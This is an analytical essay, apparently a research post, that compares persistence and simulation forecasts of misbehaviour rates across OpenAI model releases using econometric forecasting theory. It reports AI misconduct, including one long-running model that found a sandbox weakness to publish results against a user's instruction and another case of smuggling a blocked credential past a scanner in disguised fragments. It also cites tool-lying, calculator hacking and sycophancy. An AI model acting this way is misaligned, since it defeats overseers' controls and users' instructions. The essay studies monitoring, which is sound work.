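A rate can change because the model is different or because people use it differently. If d_M is the part that comes from the model and d_T the part that comes from the traffic, then

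y = x + d_M + d_T.

Simulation replays old conversations through the new model, so it picks up d_M and misses d_T. Persistence misses both. The errors are therefore

persistence: −(d_M + d_T)

simulation: e − d_T,

where e is now the simulation's own error, apart from the change in traffic. If d_T averages zero and is unrelated to the other terms, its variance adds the same amount to both expected squared errors and cancels from the comparison. Drifting traffic makes both forecasts worse without making either one the better choice. What matters is whether the change caused by the model is larger than the simulation's own error.

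Such drift can be noticeable within a few months. In its September simulation of internal coding work, OpenAI found more metagaming than it had measured earlier for GPT-5.6 and took this as a sign that the conversations had changed.

Drift does not cancel if the two forecasts use traffic from different dates. A simulation that starts from last week's conversations is less affected by drift than an old rate averaged over two months, and a rate measured on recent traffic is less affected than a simulation that starts from older conversations. A fair comparison uses the same recent data for both methods.

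### Rates that move from week to week

Williams and colleagues compared weekly rates for GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, excluding weeks with unusually small samples. For the median category, rates varied more within one model's deployment than from one model to the next.

At face value, this helps persistence in the typical category, because replacing the model adds little to the existing variation. But a few large changes can still determine most of the average error. With GPT-5.4, four categories (extremism, evaluation awareness, calculator hacking and lying about tools) produced two-thirds of persistence's squared error.

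The finding also seems to favour the version of persistence that uses only the latest weeks. But the comparison reflects changes that OpenAI made during each deployment, such as updates to the system prompt (the model's standing instructions), and some of the weekly variation is chance. If GPT-5.2's 200,000 conversations were spread evenly over its sampling period, each week had about 27,000 conversations and about five hateful replies. Two such weeks would typically differ by a factor of nearly two by chance alone.

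How many weeks to use depends on how common the behaviour is. Suppose the log rate follows a random walk whose weekly change has variance ω², and each week contains K cases. Averaging the last w weeks gives an error variance, as an estimate of the current rate, of roughly

1/(wK) + ω²w/3.

As the window w grows, the first term, counting noise, shrinks, and the second, the error from including out-of-date weeks, increases. Their total is smallest when w is about √(3/(Kω²)).

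If true rates drift by about 10 per cent a week (a guess, since nobody has published a figure with the counting noise removed), the best averaging window for hate is about eight weeks, slightly longer than GPT-5.2's whole sampling period. The best window for fabricated facts is about two weeks, because they produced about 72 cases a week. The latest weeks are therefore a better baseline for common misbehaviour, but the average over the whole deployment is safer for rare misbehaviour unless the developer grades many more conversations.

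This calculation assumes that changes last. If a rate rises over Christmas and then returns to normal, a longer average is better even for common behaviour, much as it was for US inflation after 1984. But the developer knows when it made its own changes. If the rate shifted when it rewrote the system prompt in mid-January, the developer can start the averaging window there.

### Measuring the new model instead of extrapolating

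The economic record described earlier gives less reason for pessimism about simulation than it seems to. An economist forecasting next year's inflation has to extrapolate from past relations because next year's economy doesn't exist yet. But the candidate model already exists, so a developer can give it a hundred thousand real conversations today and count what it does. This measures the part of the change that comes from the model.

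A developer can also run the old and new models on the same conversations, so that differences in traffic don't affect the comparison. OpenAI gave this as an advantage of replaying coding tasks through GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, since the rates it gets from monitoring real use also reflect changes in the tasks. Economists, by contrast, can't rerun last year's economy under next year's conditions.

A model's misbehaviour rate depends on how people use it, and much of that use is still unknown before release. OpenAI is especially concerned that people will adapt to what a new model can do. If a model becomes good enough to manage someone's email, people will ask it to do so, but traffic from the previous model will contain few such requests. In the GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI warned for similar reasons that its coding simulation was not a direct measure of safety in external use.

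This reply weakens the case for simulation without supporting persistence, because the last rate also comes from the old users, tools and prompts. Simulation has an advantage when the developer has already decided on a new system prompt or tool, because the developer can include it in the replay.

Persistence, which uses the last release's rate as the forecast, has an advantage in two situations. One is when the simulated product is unrealistic. The last rate comes from real tools and real users, so it avoids the errors that come from imitating them, which were simulation's main problem with GPT-5.4. OpenAI expects these errors to be easier to fix than those caused by changes in what people ask, so this advantage may shrink.

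The other situation is when the developer reacts after release. Suppose a new model doubles the hate rate, and within a week the developer halves it again with a new system prompt. A study that starts measuring seven days after release, as the GPT-5.4 study did, would find no change. Persistence would look perfect, and simulation would look wrong by a factor of two even though it had correctly predicted the model's rate before the prompt changed. In the formula, d_T now offsets d_M instead of being unrelated to it. A long record of accurate persistence forecasts could partly reflect a safety team's work to bring rates back to their usual level, so it would be a mistake to treat that record as a reason to do less of that work.

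### What a developer can see before release

A small update favours persistence, because it should leave m² + τ² small. The developer knows whether it retrained the model from scratch or only adjusted it, but nobody has published how well this predicts changes in misbehaviour. The simulation can also show whether the old and new models behave differently on the same conversations, but so far this has been a weak clue to whether the real rate will change. Williams and colleagues published 27 disallowed-content comparisons, and in twelve of them the simulated rates of the two models differed by a factor of at least 1.5. The real rate changed by that much in seven of those twelve, and also in six of the other fifteen. For GPT-5.2, all three large simulated changes were false alarms.

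A poor simulator also favours persistence. Same-model resampling, which replays the current model on its own traffic, can reveal some of the simulator's faults, but a good result is only weak reassurance. The test uses the right conversations and a model whose behaviour in the product is already known, so it leaves out some of what can go wrong with a new model. On the nine disallowed-content categories, replaying GPT-5.1 gave a mean squared log error of 0.09, but the simulation forecast for GPT-5.2 had an error of 0.69. Replaying GPT-5.2 gave 0.05, and the simulation forecast for GPT-5.4 had an error of 0.28. A developer who had compared the 0.09 with the large changes that came with GPT-5.1 would have chosen simulation for GPT-5.2, but persistence would have been better.

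A stable product helps both forecasts, but it helps persistence more, because persistence can't account for planned changes. Some products now change so often that it is hard to say what the last rate is. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), a safety report on updates to two of its models, came out on 7 October, and OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists another update to Luna dated 29 October. If the first update went live on the day of the report, a study with the GPT-5.4 schedule would have measured it from 14 to 28 October and finished one day before the next update.

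Frequent misbehaviour favours the last rate over a simulator with a lasting bias, because more cases make the last rate more precise but don't remove the simulator's bias. The three categories with rates above 200 per 100,000 turns for GPT-5.2 (fabricated facts, concealed uncertainty and misrepresented work completion) fit this pattern. None rose by more than about 20 per cent, and the last rate was a better forecast than simulation for all three. But even a precise rate can be a poor forecast if the model's behaviour changes. Lying about tools was also fairly common with GPT-5.2, at 65.0 per 100,000 turns, and its rate more than tripled with GPT-5.4.

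## What happens to each forecast when something fundamental changes?

Economists call a lasting change in the process that produces the data a structural break. The economists Michael Clements and David Hendry showed which kind of break damages forecasts most and why naive methods recover from it so quickly. Their theory explains much of why no-change forecasts have done well in economics, but it offers less support for persistence before an AI release, when the break may not have happened yet.

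### When the mean shifts

Suppose a misbehaviour rate tends to return to a mean of 20 per 100,000 turns, closing half of any gap in each period:

next rate = mean + ½ × (current rate − mean).

A forecaster has estimated this relation exactly from a long record. If the rate is 30 now, the fitted model forecasts 25 for the next period. Then the mean shifts to 40 and the forecaster doesn't notice. Without random noise, the rate rises from 20 to 30, then 35, then 37.5.

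| Period after the shift | Actual rate | Fitted model | Persistence | Fitted model plus its last error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 20 (10 too low) | 20 (10 too low) | 20 (10 too low) |
| 2 | 35 | 25 (10 too low) | 30 (5 too low) | 35 (exact) |
| 3 | 37.5 | 27.5 (10 too low) | 35 (2.5 too low) | 37.5 (exact) |

The fitted model's forecast is 10 too low every time until someone re-estimates the mean. In the second period it forecasts a fall from 30 to 25, because the formula still pulls the forecast back towards 20, but the rate rises to 35. Persistence doesn't use an estimated mean, so its error shrinks quickly. If the rate had jumped straight to 40 and stayed there, persistence would have missed once, by 20, and then been exactly right.

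All the forecasts are equally wrong in the first period after the change. Hendry (2005) stresses in *Robustifying Forecasts from Equilibrium-correction Systems* that naive methods are no less biased than fitted models when the break comes after the forecast. They do better only in forecasts made after the break.

The fitted model in this example was perfect until the mean moved, so a good fit to past data doesn't protect against such a change. In *An Overview of Forecasting Facing Breaks*, Castle, Clements and Hendry (2016) call this a location shift and show that other faults do less harm. Leaving out a relevant variable makes forecasts less precise but doesn't bias them, as long as the process being forecast stays stable. Even a change in the model's other coefficients mostly adds scatter if the means stay the same.

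### Repairing the forecast, and the price

The last column of the table uses intercept correction, an old practice among economic forecasters, who add the model's latest error to its next forecast. The corrected model misses by 10 once and is exact after that.

Hendry's robust forecast uses the same estimated speed of adjustment but applies it to the latest change in the rate instead of the gap from the old mean, so the old mean drops out of the calculation. In the second period the rate has just risen by 10, so the forecast is 30 + ½ × 10, or 35. One period later it is 35 + ½ × 5, or 37.5. For forecasts one period ahead, this gives the same result as adding the last error.

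Both repairs add error when the rate is noisy, which doesn't show in the example because it has no noise. Suppose unpredictable noise with variance σ² affects the rate each period. If nothing has broken, the fitted model's error has variance σ². The corrected forecast also includes the previous period's noise, so its error has variance 2σ². If a break makes the fitted model miss by b every time, its expected squared error becomes b² + σ², while the corrected forecast's is still 2σ². The correction therefore reduces expected squared error only if b is larger than σ. In the example, σ would have to be less than 10.

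Persistence adds less error than this when nothing has changed. In the example, its expected squared error is 4/3 of σ², a third more than the fitted model's.

Hendry tested these ideas on a break with a known cause. In 1984 a Banking Act legalised interest on chequing accounts in the UK, and people began to hold much more money in them. An existing model of the demand for money left out the new interest payments, so its equilibrium was wrong by about half the money stock. The table gives errors for quarterly money growth, adjusted for inflation, over the next five years.

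| Forecast | Average error, % | Root mean square error, % |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 4.4 | 4.9 |
| Old model, robust version | 0.4 | 1.8 |
| Same growth as last quarter | under 0.001 | 2.25 |
| Model that includes the new interest payments | 0.06 | 1.14 |
| The same model, robust version | 0.05 | 1.79 |

The old model forecast a large fall in money holdings during the biggest sustained rise on record. The robust version removed most of that error, and so did the naive rule that growth would stay the same. But a forecaster who understood the Act did best of all, and making that forecaster's model robust raised its error from 1.14 to 1.79. (All four model forecasts used the actual interest and inflation rates for each quarter, so they were easier to make than real forecasts.)

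Intercept correction can also make forecasts worse at longer horizons. Clements and Hendry (1996), in *Intercept Corrections and Structural Change*, fitted a model of British wages, prices and unemployment to data up to 1979 and forecast the years to early 1993. For wages one quarter ahead, adding the last error cut the average miss from 0.9 to 0.1 per cent. Three years ahead, it cut the average miss from 8.9 to 3.2 per cent but raised the standard deviation of the errors from 3.7 to 12.2, so the root mean square error rose from about 9.6 to 12.6 per cent. Adding the average of the last four errors gave a lower root mean square error, about 9.0 per cent, because averaging removes some of the noise.

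The protection helps with some series and not others, even within one crisis. Castle and colleagues compared forecasts of UK output growth and unemployment around the recession that began in 2008. For annual output growth, a standard statistical model had a root mean square error of 2.0 percentage points, and its robust version had 1.1. Persistence had an error of 1.6, because growth kept falling after the initial drop. For unemployment, the standard model did best, with an error of 0.9, against 1.0 for persistence and 1.1 for the robust version. Output fell by 6 per cent, but unemployment rose only from 5.5 to 8 per cent, in line with its usual relation to interest rates and growth. A new AI model could likewise depart from the past pattern for one kind of misbehaviour but not for others.

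### How much old data to keep

*Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks* (Pesaran and Timmermann, 2006) shows that discarding all data from before a break can make forecasts worse. The older data add bias but also reduce noise. Keeping them is more often worthwhile when the break is small, when there are few observations since the break, or when the data became noisier at the break.

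For a simple average the trade-off takes one line. Suppose the mean moved by δ, there are n₁ observations from before the break and n₂ from after it, and each has noise variance σ². Averaging all of them beats using only the new ones when

δ² < σ²(1/n₁ + 1/n₂).

The right-hand side is the variance of the difference between the two sample means. Roughly, the forecaster should pool the data if the break is too small to detect reliably.

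This matters when a developer changes a model's standing instructions during its deployment. Suppose the change raises the rate of hateful replies from 18 to 25 per 100,000, and the developer has graded 200,000 turns from before it and 20,000 from after. The new sample will contain about five hateful replies, so an estimate from it alone has a typical error of 11 per 100,000. Pooling the two samples gives an estimate that is about 6 too low on average, but its typical error, including that bias, is 7. With 100,000 new turns, the new data alone become slightly better, with a typical error of 5.0 compared with 5.3 for the pooled estimate.

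Pesaran and Timmermann assume that no further break occurs during the forecast period. A developer about to replace its model can't assume this. Whichever window of past data it chooses, all the data come from the old model.

### Every release forecast comes just before a possible break

Economists usually make many forecasts between one break and the next, so a method that misses the break and then recovers may be wrong for one quarter and roughly right for the next twenty. A developer, by contrast, makes one forecast per model, just before the change that might invalidate it. Persistence always misses that change, and by the time it has caught up, the developer is preparing another model.

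Persistence's recovery after a change can be of little use. Over the four GPT-5 models, hate rates per 100,000 turns were 11.4, 38.0, 17.8 and 39.0, so persistence was wrong by factors of 3.3, 2.1 and 2.2. After GPT-5.1, it forecast the new, higher rate of 38.0 for GPT-5.2, but the rate fell to 17.8. If the rate had stayed near 38, the same forecast would have looked excellent.

The GPT-5.1 figure alone could not have shown which of these would happen. Castle and colleagues point out that a single strange value at the end of a series looks the same whether it comes from a break or from a measurement error. A forecaster should adopt the new level after a break but ignore it after an error. A developer can check for measurement errors by grading the conversations again, but this will not show whether a real change will last into the next model.

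Simulation doesn't rely on an estimated mean that can go out of date, but it can still be biased. An intercept correction would multiply each new simulation forecast by the ratio of the actual rate to the forecast rate for the previous release. We can test this on GPT-5.4 with the rates that Williams and colleagues published for nine disallowed-content categories. Correcting each category by its own GPT-5.2 error would have made eight of the nine forecasts worse and raised the mean squared log error from 0.28 to 1.15. Only the forecast for harassment, where simulation's bias was steady, would have improved. A single correction for all nine categories would have worked better. The GPT-5.2 forecasts were about 30 per cent too low on average, and multiplying every GPT-5.4 forecast by 1.42 would have reduced the error to 0.20.

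This agrees with Clements and Hendry's result that correcting by an average of several errors is safer than correcting by one, though it comes from only nine categories and one release. The correction might not work again, because OpenAI has since rebuilt much of its pipeline. That is a structural break in the simulator, and the old 30 per cent may be unrelated to the new simulator's bias.

The old rates can still be good forecasts after retraining changes a model's parameters. GPT-5.4 concealed uncertainty almost exactly as often as GPT-5.2 did. In *Forecasting in the Presence of Instabilities*, Rossi (2021) similarly points out that breaks in an economic model's parameters are neither necessary nor sufficient for its forecasting performance to change. Rossi therefore recommends testing forecasting ability directly, and measuring it over particular periods instead of averaging over the whole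 record. For AI releases, this means comparing how well each method forecast the effects of past changes like the one now planned. Few releases have been scored, so the comparison will have to rely mostly on what caused past breaks.

### Deliberate retraining

Castle and colleagues list six conditions for forecasting a structural break. The break must be predictable, relevant information must exist, and the forecaster must have it in time. The forecasting model must use that information, there must be a practical way to choose such a model, and the resulting forecast must be accurate enough to help. Economists seldom meet all these conditions. Castle, Fawcett and Hendry (2008), in *Forecasting with Equilibrium-correction Models during Structural Breaks*, thought the methods of the day could not predict the timing, form and size of such breaks.

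A developer has an advantage because it can test the new model before release. A simulation on old traffic may reveal the break, depending on what caused it.

The easiest case is a change that the developer intended. OpenAI trained GPT-5 to be less sycophantic, meaning less prone to flatter users and agree with them regardless of the facts. The GPT-5 system card of August 2025 reports that, in early measurements of real use, sycophancy was 69 per cent lower than with GPT-4o among free users and 75 per cent lower among paying users. Persistence would have predicted 3.2 times the measured rate for free users and 4 times the measured rate for paying users.

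Simulation could probably have predicted this, because sycophancy shows up in single replies and many old conversations include requests for opinions on the user's plans or writing. The main difficulty is that GPT-4o's flattery would remain in the earlier replies, and GPT-5 might have continued in the same tone. OpenAI published no simulated rate for sycophancy at the time, so nobody can say how accurate one would have been.

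The developer also knows what it was trying to change, so it can forecast the direction of the change without extra work. But training doesn't always have the intended effect. OpenAI used to give its coding models extra cautious instructions so that they wouldn't overwrite users' work. It trained GPT-5.6 to avoid this without the instructions, but reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.83 on avoiding overwrites in a difficult test, slightly below GPT-5.5's 0.88. Both models scored 0.44 on completing the task correctly while also avoiding overwrites.

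### Accidental changes

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and the model became so flattering and agreeable that the company began to withdraw the update three days later. OpenAI wrote that May that its standard tests had looked good and that users in a small live trial had seemed to like the new version. Some of its expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway. None of the tests it used to decide on releases measured sycophancy.

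Persistence would have forecast no change from the GPT-4o update. A simulation on old traffic would very likely have produced the flattering replies, since users met them in ordinary conversation, but it would have given a warning only if a grader counted them. Sycophancy is not among the twenty categories in the GPT-5.4 study either, although emotional reliance and the reinforcement of delusions overlap with it. The same simulation run on the GPT-4o update could therefore have produced many flattering replies and still reported low rates in all twenty categories.

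An audit of the simulated replies might have caught the increase in flattery, but that would have been harder than finding a new kind of misbehaviour. Because earlier models flattered people too, an auditor would have had to read both models' replies to the same conversations to notice that flattery had become much more common.

OpenAI's live trial contained better evidence than any simulation because it gave the updated model to real users. Running a sycophancy grader over their conversations would have measured the new rate of sycophancy directly, but OpenAI was measuring something else.

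### New abilities and longer tasks

Traffic from the previous model predicts a new model's behaviour less well when the new model can keep going where its predecessor would have stopped. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model built to work on its own for very long periods. OpenAI gave it to a limited number of staff and monitored its work. The model misbehaved in ways that the existing pre-release tests had not revealed, and the company suspended access.

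In one case a user told the model to post its results only to Slack, the company's messaging service, but the instructions for the public benchmark it was working on said to submit them on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the restricted environment meant to cut it off from outside systems, and then submitted the results publicly. Earlier models had given up at this point. In another case a scanner blocked the model from using an access credential. The model split the credential into two disguised fragments and rejoined them while the program ran.

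The old model's rate for this kind of escape would have been close to zero, so the persistence forecast would have been too. A simulation on old traffic might have shown part of the change. If the old conversations included tasks that earlier models abandoned at a sandbox restriction, the new model could have kept trying. But it could have escaped only if the simulated sandbox had the same weakness as the real one, and a second language model imitating the tools would have had to reproduce a flaw that nobody knew about. Old traffic also contains few tasks that take days, because users had no reason to give them to a model that couldn't finish them.

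Replaying tasks became more useful once OpenAI had traffic from the new model. It reran a small set of internal tasks where the model had misbehaved, this time with new safeguards, including a monitor that follows each whole task and can pause it. The monitor caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything it missed to be low severity. The model didn't always repeat its earlier actions, partly because of chance and partly because OpenAI could not recreate the original conditions exactly. OpenAI concludes that tests should match the length of the tasks in real use.

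Williams and colleagues warn that their results do not cover step changes in ability, and the long-running model is an example of one. For very rare failures, they suggest replaying more of the conversations most likely to provoke those failures, then correcting the rates for this selection. They add that this would not help with a risk that comes from a new ability if the old conversations never use that ability.

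### Behaviour with no earlier rate

Calculator hacking, the misuse of the browser tool for arithmetic, first appeared with GPT-5.1 in November 2025, so there was no earlier rate for the persistence forecast to use. If OpenAI had tracked the behaviour and found no cases in 200,000 GPT-5 replies, the smoothed forecast would have been 0.25 per 100,000 turns. By GPT-5.2, the measured rate was 11.0 per 100,000 turns, 44 times as high.

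Simulation on old traffic could have revealed this behaviour, and the retrospective audit mentioned earlier did find it. The behaviour was new, but it arose in circumstances that old traffic already contained, since GPT-5 had a browser and its users were asking questions that involved some arithmetic. The main difference with the long-running model is that its worst actions depended on tasks and environments that old traffic didn't contain.

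Finding a new behaviour is also easier than measuring it. The method that would have revealed calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 later underestimated its rate in GPT-5.4 by a factor of 21. A few clear examples are enough for a developer to decide whether to investigate, but estimating the rate also requires a realistic browser.

Williams and colleagues know of no other significant new misbehaviour in ChatGPT traffic across the GPT-5 releases they studied. One case in three new models suggests that such surprises are neither constant nor very rare, but the sample is far too small for a useful estimate of how often they happen.

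### Signs that a break is coming

A large difference between the old and new models in a pre-release test may be a sign that the developer should distrust the old rates. As the previous section showed, large simulated differences have been a weak sign. The same 27 comparisons from Williams and colleagues can also be used to check Challenging Prompts, OpenAI's set of difficult prompts. The table shows how often the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 when the test result had changed by that much and when it had not.

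| Test | Real rate changed when the test result had | Real rate changed when the test result had not |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 7 of 12 | 6 of 15 |
| Challenging Prompts | 7 of 17 | 6 of 10 |

Real rates changed in 13 of the 27 cases overall, so large differences on the difficult prompts did not help predict a change. For GPT-5.2, results on the difficult prompts changed by at least that factor in eight of the nine categories, but the real rate did so in only three of those eight. These samples are too small to show that the difficult prompts are misleading, but they give no reason to treat a jump in those results as a sign that real rates will change.

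The developer's own record of what it changed is more certain but less specific. A developer knows when it has used a new training method, added a tool or rewritten the standing instructions, but it can't tell from this which rates will move. Nobody has published a comparison of such records with later changes in misbehaviour. OpenAI knew that it had changed GPT-4o's training and still didn't expect the result. Its expert testers' unease turned out to be the better sign, though there is no count of how often testers feel uneasy about models that turn out fine.

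Limited internal use has the best record so far, with two known successes. It exposed the long-running model's behaviour, and when OpenAI monitored staff use of GPT-5.6 Sol, it found an increase in severe misbehaviour about as large as its coding simulation had predicted. OpenAI suspects the increase came partly from Sol's greater persistence at the highest reasoning settings, which its staff use heavily. This evidence comes from real tasks and real tools, so it doesn't depend on how well a simulation imitates the product. But staff who mostly write code will reveal little about hate or self-harm in ChatGPT, and monitoring them detects misbehaviour only after it has happened to someone.

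Greater persistence is a warning sign, and a developer can check for it before anyone uses the model by giving it tasks that its predecessor abandoned. If the new model keeps working on them, the last release's rate and a simulation on old traffic are both based on models that stopped sooner. In that situation, OpenAI restored access to a few people at a time, with monitors that could interrupt the model's work.

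## What would show that simulation adds information?

A simulation can be less accurate than persistence and still add information, so accuracy and added information need separate tests. On the GPT-5.4 data, the evidence that simulation adds information is stronger than the evidence that it is more accurate, but both depend heavily on a single category.

An invented example shows how one of the claims can be true when another is false. Suppose four kinds of misbehaviour each occurred 20 times per 100,000 turns with the old model, and the simulation's estimate is always exactly half the true rate.

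| Kind of misbehaviour | New model's real rate | Persistence | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 16 | 20 | 8 |
| B | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| C | 24 | 20 | 12 |
| D | 30 | 20 | 15 |

Persistence is more accurate for all four rates, because it is never wrong by more than a factor of 1.5, while simulation always forecasts half the true rate. But anyone who knew about simulation's error could double its forecasts and get every rate exactly right. Persistence forecasts the same rate for all four, so it could not show that D had become nearly twice as common as A.

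### Testing which forecast is more accurate

The standard test of accuracy is one that Diebold and Mariano proposed in 1995. The forecaster scores both forecasts on each occasion, subtracts one score from the other and averages the differences. Dividing that average by its standard error gives the test statistic, which Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, write as

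t = √n × (average difference) / (standard deviation of the differences),

where n is the number of occasions. The standard deviation needs an adjustment if the differences are related to one another. If the forecasts are equally good, t will exceed about 1.64 in a given direction only 5 per cent of the time.

For GPT-5.4, negative log-likelihood (NLL) was lower for persistence than for simulation by an average of 3.2 per 100,000 turns, with a standard deviation of 34.7 across the twenty categories. This gives a standard error of 7.8 and a t of 0.4, which is far too small to show that either method predicts better. The corresponding p-value is 0.66, the same as in OpenAI's sign-flip test.

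Because the differences varied so much, simulation would have needed an average lead of about 13 per 100,000 turns to pass. Its lead was that large in only one category, lying about tools.

### Why an informative forecast can lose

Clark and West (2005), in *Approximately Normal Tests for Equal Predictive Accuracy in Nested Models*, studied a similar problem in economics. Estimating extra coefficients adds noise to forecasts, so a larger model whose extra variables are useless should forecast less accurately than the simple one. A test that takes equal accuracy as its null hypothesis is therefore biased against the larger model.

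Their correction is easy to follow for persistence and simulation. For each category, let d be the change that really occurred and g the change that simulation predicted, both as natural logarithms and both measured from GPT-5.2's real rate. Persistence predicts no change, so its squared error is d². Simulation's squared error is

(d − g)² = d² − 2dg + g².

If the predicted changes (g) were noise unrelated to the real changes (d), dg would average zero, and simulation's mean squared error would exceed the last release's by the average of g². If the gap is smaller than that, the predictions contain some information about the real changes. Clark and West's adjusted statistic takes the last release's mean squared error minus simulation's and adds the average of g², which leaves the average of 2dg.

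For GPT-5.4, the average of g² is 0.49, so a worthless simulation would be expected to lose by 0.49. The real one lost by 0.18, an adjusted difference of 0.31 in simulation's favour. But the t-statistic for that difference is 0.9, well short of the 1.64 needed to pass. If calculator hacking is excluded, the adjusted difference is 0.56 and t is 2.2, which would pass.

The correction can matter a great deal. Clark and West compared tests with and without it on 48 sets of artificial data where the larger model's extra variables were useless. Each test should have wrongly favoured the larger model 10 per cent of the time. The unadjusted test typically did so less than 1 per cent of the time, so it would also miss many real improvements, while the adjusted test did so about 8 per cent of the time. Clark and West designed the correction for models with estimated coefficients, but simulation's noise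 comes from its pipeline and its counts. The algebra still holds, though their critical values are only a rough guide here.

### The encompassing regression

One forecast encompasses another if it already contains all the useful information in it. Fair and Shiller (1988), in *The Informational Content of Ex Ante Forecasts*, test for this by regressing the change that occurred on the changes that two forecasters predicted:

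actual change = constant + β₁ × (first forecast's change) + β₂ × (second forecast's change) + error.

If both coefficients differ from zero, each forecast contains information the other lacks. If only β₁ does, the first forecast encompasses the second, meaning that the second adds no information. Fair and Shiller applied this test to about forty quarters of forecasts of US output. They could not separate two commercial forecasters, DRI and WEFA, because their forecasts were nearly the same. The same problem arises for violence with GPT-5.4, where the two forecasts were almost identical.

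Persistence always predicts a change of zero, so it drops out of the equation. Without the constant, as in the version that Chong and Hendry published in 1986, what remains is

d = βg + error,

and the best estimate of β is the sum of dg divided by the sum of g². This β is the weight that simulation would have deserved in a combined forecast, with the other 1 − β going to the old rate. At zero, simulation adds nothing to persistence. At one, persistence adds nothing to simulation.

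β also determines which forecast was more accurate. Persistence's mean squared error minus simulation's equals (2β − 1) times the average of g², so simulation is more accurate by this measure only if β is above one half. When β is between zero and one half, simulation is less accurate than persistence but still adds information.

The table works through the calculation with the GPT-5.4 rates that Williams and colleagues published.

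| Category | Real change, d | Simulated change, g | dg | g² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator hacking | +1.16 | −1.87 | −2.17 | 3.49 |
| Evaluation awareness | −1.54 | −1.34 | +2.07 | 1.79 |
| Lying about tools | +1.16 | +1.11 | +1.29 | 1.24 |
| Confirmation hacking | −0.94 | −0.69 | +0.65 | 0.47 |
| Extremism | +1.63 | +0.37 | +0.60 | 0.14 |
| Other fifteen | | | +0.71 | 2.66 |
| Total | | | +3.14 | 9.79 |

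The weight is 3.14/9.79, or 0.32. Taken at face value, this weight means that simulation added information even though it was less accurate than persistence, and that the best forecast would have moved about a third of the way from the old rate to the simulated one.

The estimate is very imprecise. Its ordinary standard error is 0.24. The version that Fair and Shiller use, which allows some errors to be much larger than others, is 0.39 and gives a 95 per cent interval from about −0.5 to 1.1. The data are therefore compatible with simulation adding no information and also with simulation making the old rate redundant.

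Removing a single category can change the weight a lot. Without calculator hacking, the weight is 0.84, with an interval from about 0.4 to 1.3, and simulation looks like a much better forecast than the last release's behaviour. Removing evaluation awareness instead lowers it to 0.13. Trusting the 0.84 means assuming that OpenAI has fixed the problem with the browser tool and that no other category will fail as badly next time.

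Putting the constant back raises the weight to 0.45, or to 0.96 if calculator hacking is excluded, because the constant corrects for the simulation's tendency to predict rates that are too low. Fair and Shiller include a constant because two worthless forecasts can otherwise get some weight when the variable tends to rise. But the constant here is calculated from GPT-5.4's own outcomes, which nobody had before the release.

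The calculation also has a flaw that favours simulation. Both d and g start from GPT-5.2's measured rate, so an error in that rate pushes both in the same direction. GPT-5.2's extremism rate is based on only one or two cases. If chance made it too low, the real and simulated rates for GPT-5.4 would both appear to have risen, and simulation would seem, in the regression, to have predicted a change that never happened.

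A developer can largely avoid this flaw by measuring g, the simulated change, from a replay of the old model instead of from its real rate. Williams and colleagues published such replays for the nine disallowed-content categories. The weight for those nine is 1.6 when g is measured from the real rate and 1.5 when it is measured from the replay, so the flaw seems to have made little difference.

### Twenty categories, one release

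Because one fault can affect many forecasts at once, twenty categories are not twenty independent tests. If the average correlation between the categories' score differences is ρ, then n categories are worth about

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.2, twenty categories are worth about four. Nobody has published an estimate of the correlation, and one release is too little data to produce a good one.

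The GPT-5.2 forecasts show how strongly predictions can depend on each other. Simulation predicted that all nine disallowed-content rates would fall, and six did. These forecasts may be closer to one partly correct prediction, that GPT-5.2 would be safer all round, than to nine separate predictions with six successes.

Even if the categories were independent, one release could show only that simulation provided useful information about that release. Running the encompassing regression separately for each release, on the same nine disallowed-content categories, gives weights that differ greatly between releases.

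| Release | Weight on simulation | Weight without extremism |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.1 | 0.03 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.6 | 0.9 |

A weight above one means the real changes were larger than the simulated ones. Simulation should have received most or all of the weight for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4, but almost none for GPT-5.2. How much the weight varies between releases is a better guide to uncertainty about the next release than any standard error calculated within a single release, but three releases are too few to measure that variation well.

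### Replaying the old model as a control

Simulation could predict well because it captures how the new model behaves, or merely because it gives a fresh measurement of how common each misbehaviour is in this traffic. To separate these explanations, the developer replays the *old* model on the same conversations through the same pipeline and treats the result as a forecast for the new model. This forecast contains no information about the new model, so simulating the new model should predict better if it captures that model's behaviour.

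The published replays allow this comparison for three releases. The table gives mean squared log errors over the nine disallowed-content categories.

| Forecast for | Replay of the old model | Replay of the new model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.57 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.36 | 0.69 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.62 | 0.28 |

For GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4, using the new model's replies instead of the previous model's removed more than half the error. This is good evidence that simulation detected real differences between models, because nothing else changed between the two columns. For GPT-5.2, the same switch almost doubled the error, so a developer would have predicted its rates better by replaying GPT-5.1 than by running GPT-5.2.

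Sheahan and Carroll gave the same public WildChat conversations to five OpenAI models, then ranked the models in each of 18 categories, once by simulated rate and once by real rate. The average rank correlation was 0.57, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, and an average that high would very rarely occur by chance. Because every model received the same conversations, the simulated rankings must reflect the models' own behaviour. They did not test whether each model's predecessor would have predicted the rankings equally well.

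### Can anyone tell beforehand which forecast will win?

A developer preparing a release needs to know which forecast will be better this time, and an average over past releases may not show that. Giacomini and White (2006), in *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability*, designed a test for this purpose and a two-step rule for choosing a forecast. The forecaster first checks whether something known in advance has predicted the difference between the two forecasts' scores. If it has, the forecaster uses its current value to predict the next difference and picks the forecast expected to score better.

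For GPT-5.4, the size of the change that simulation predicted was not a useful guide to when simulation would be more accurate than the old rate. Simulation was closer to the real rate in four of the eight categories where its prediction differed from the old rate by a factor of at least 1.5, and in seven of the other twelve. If simulation tended to be more accurate when it predicted the largest changes, a developer could use the old rate by default and switch to simulation whenever the two differed widely.

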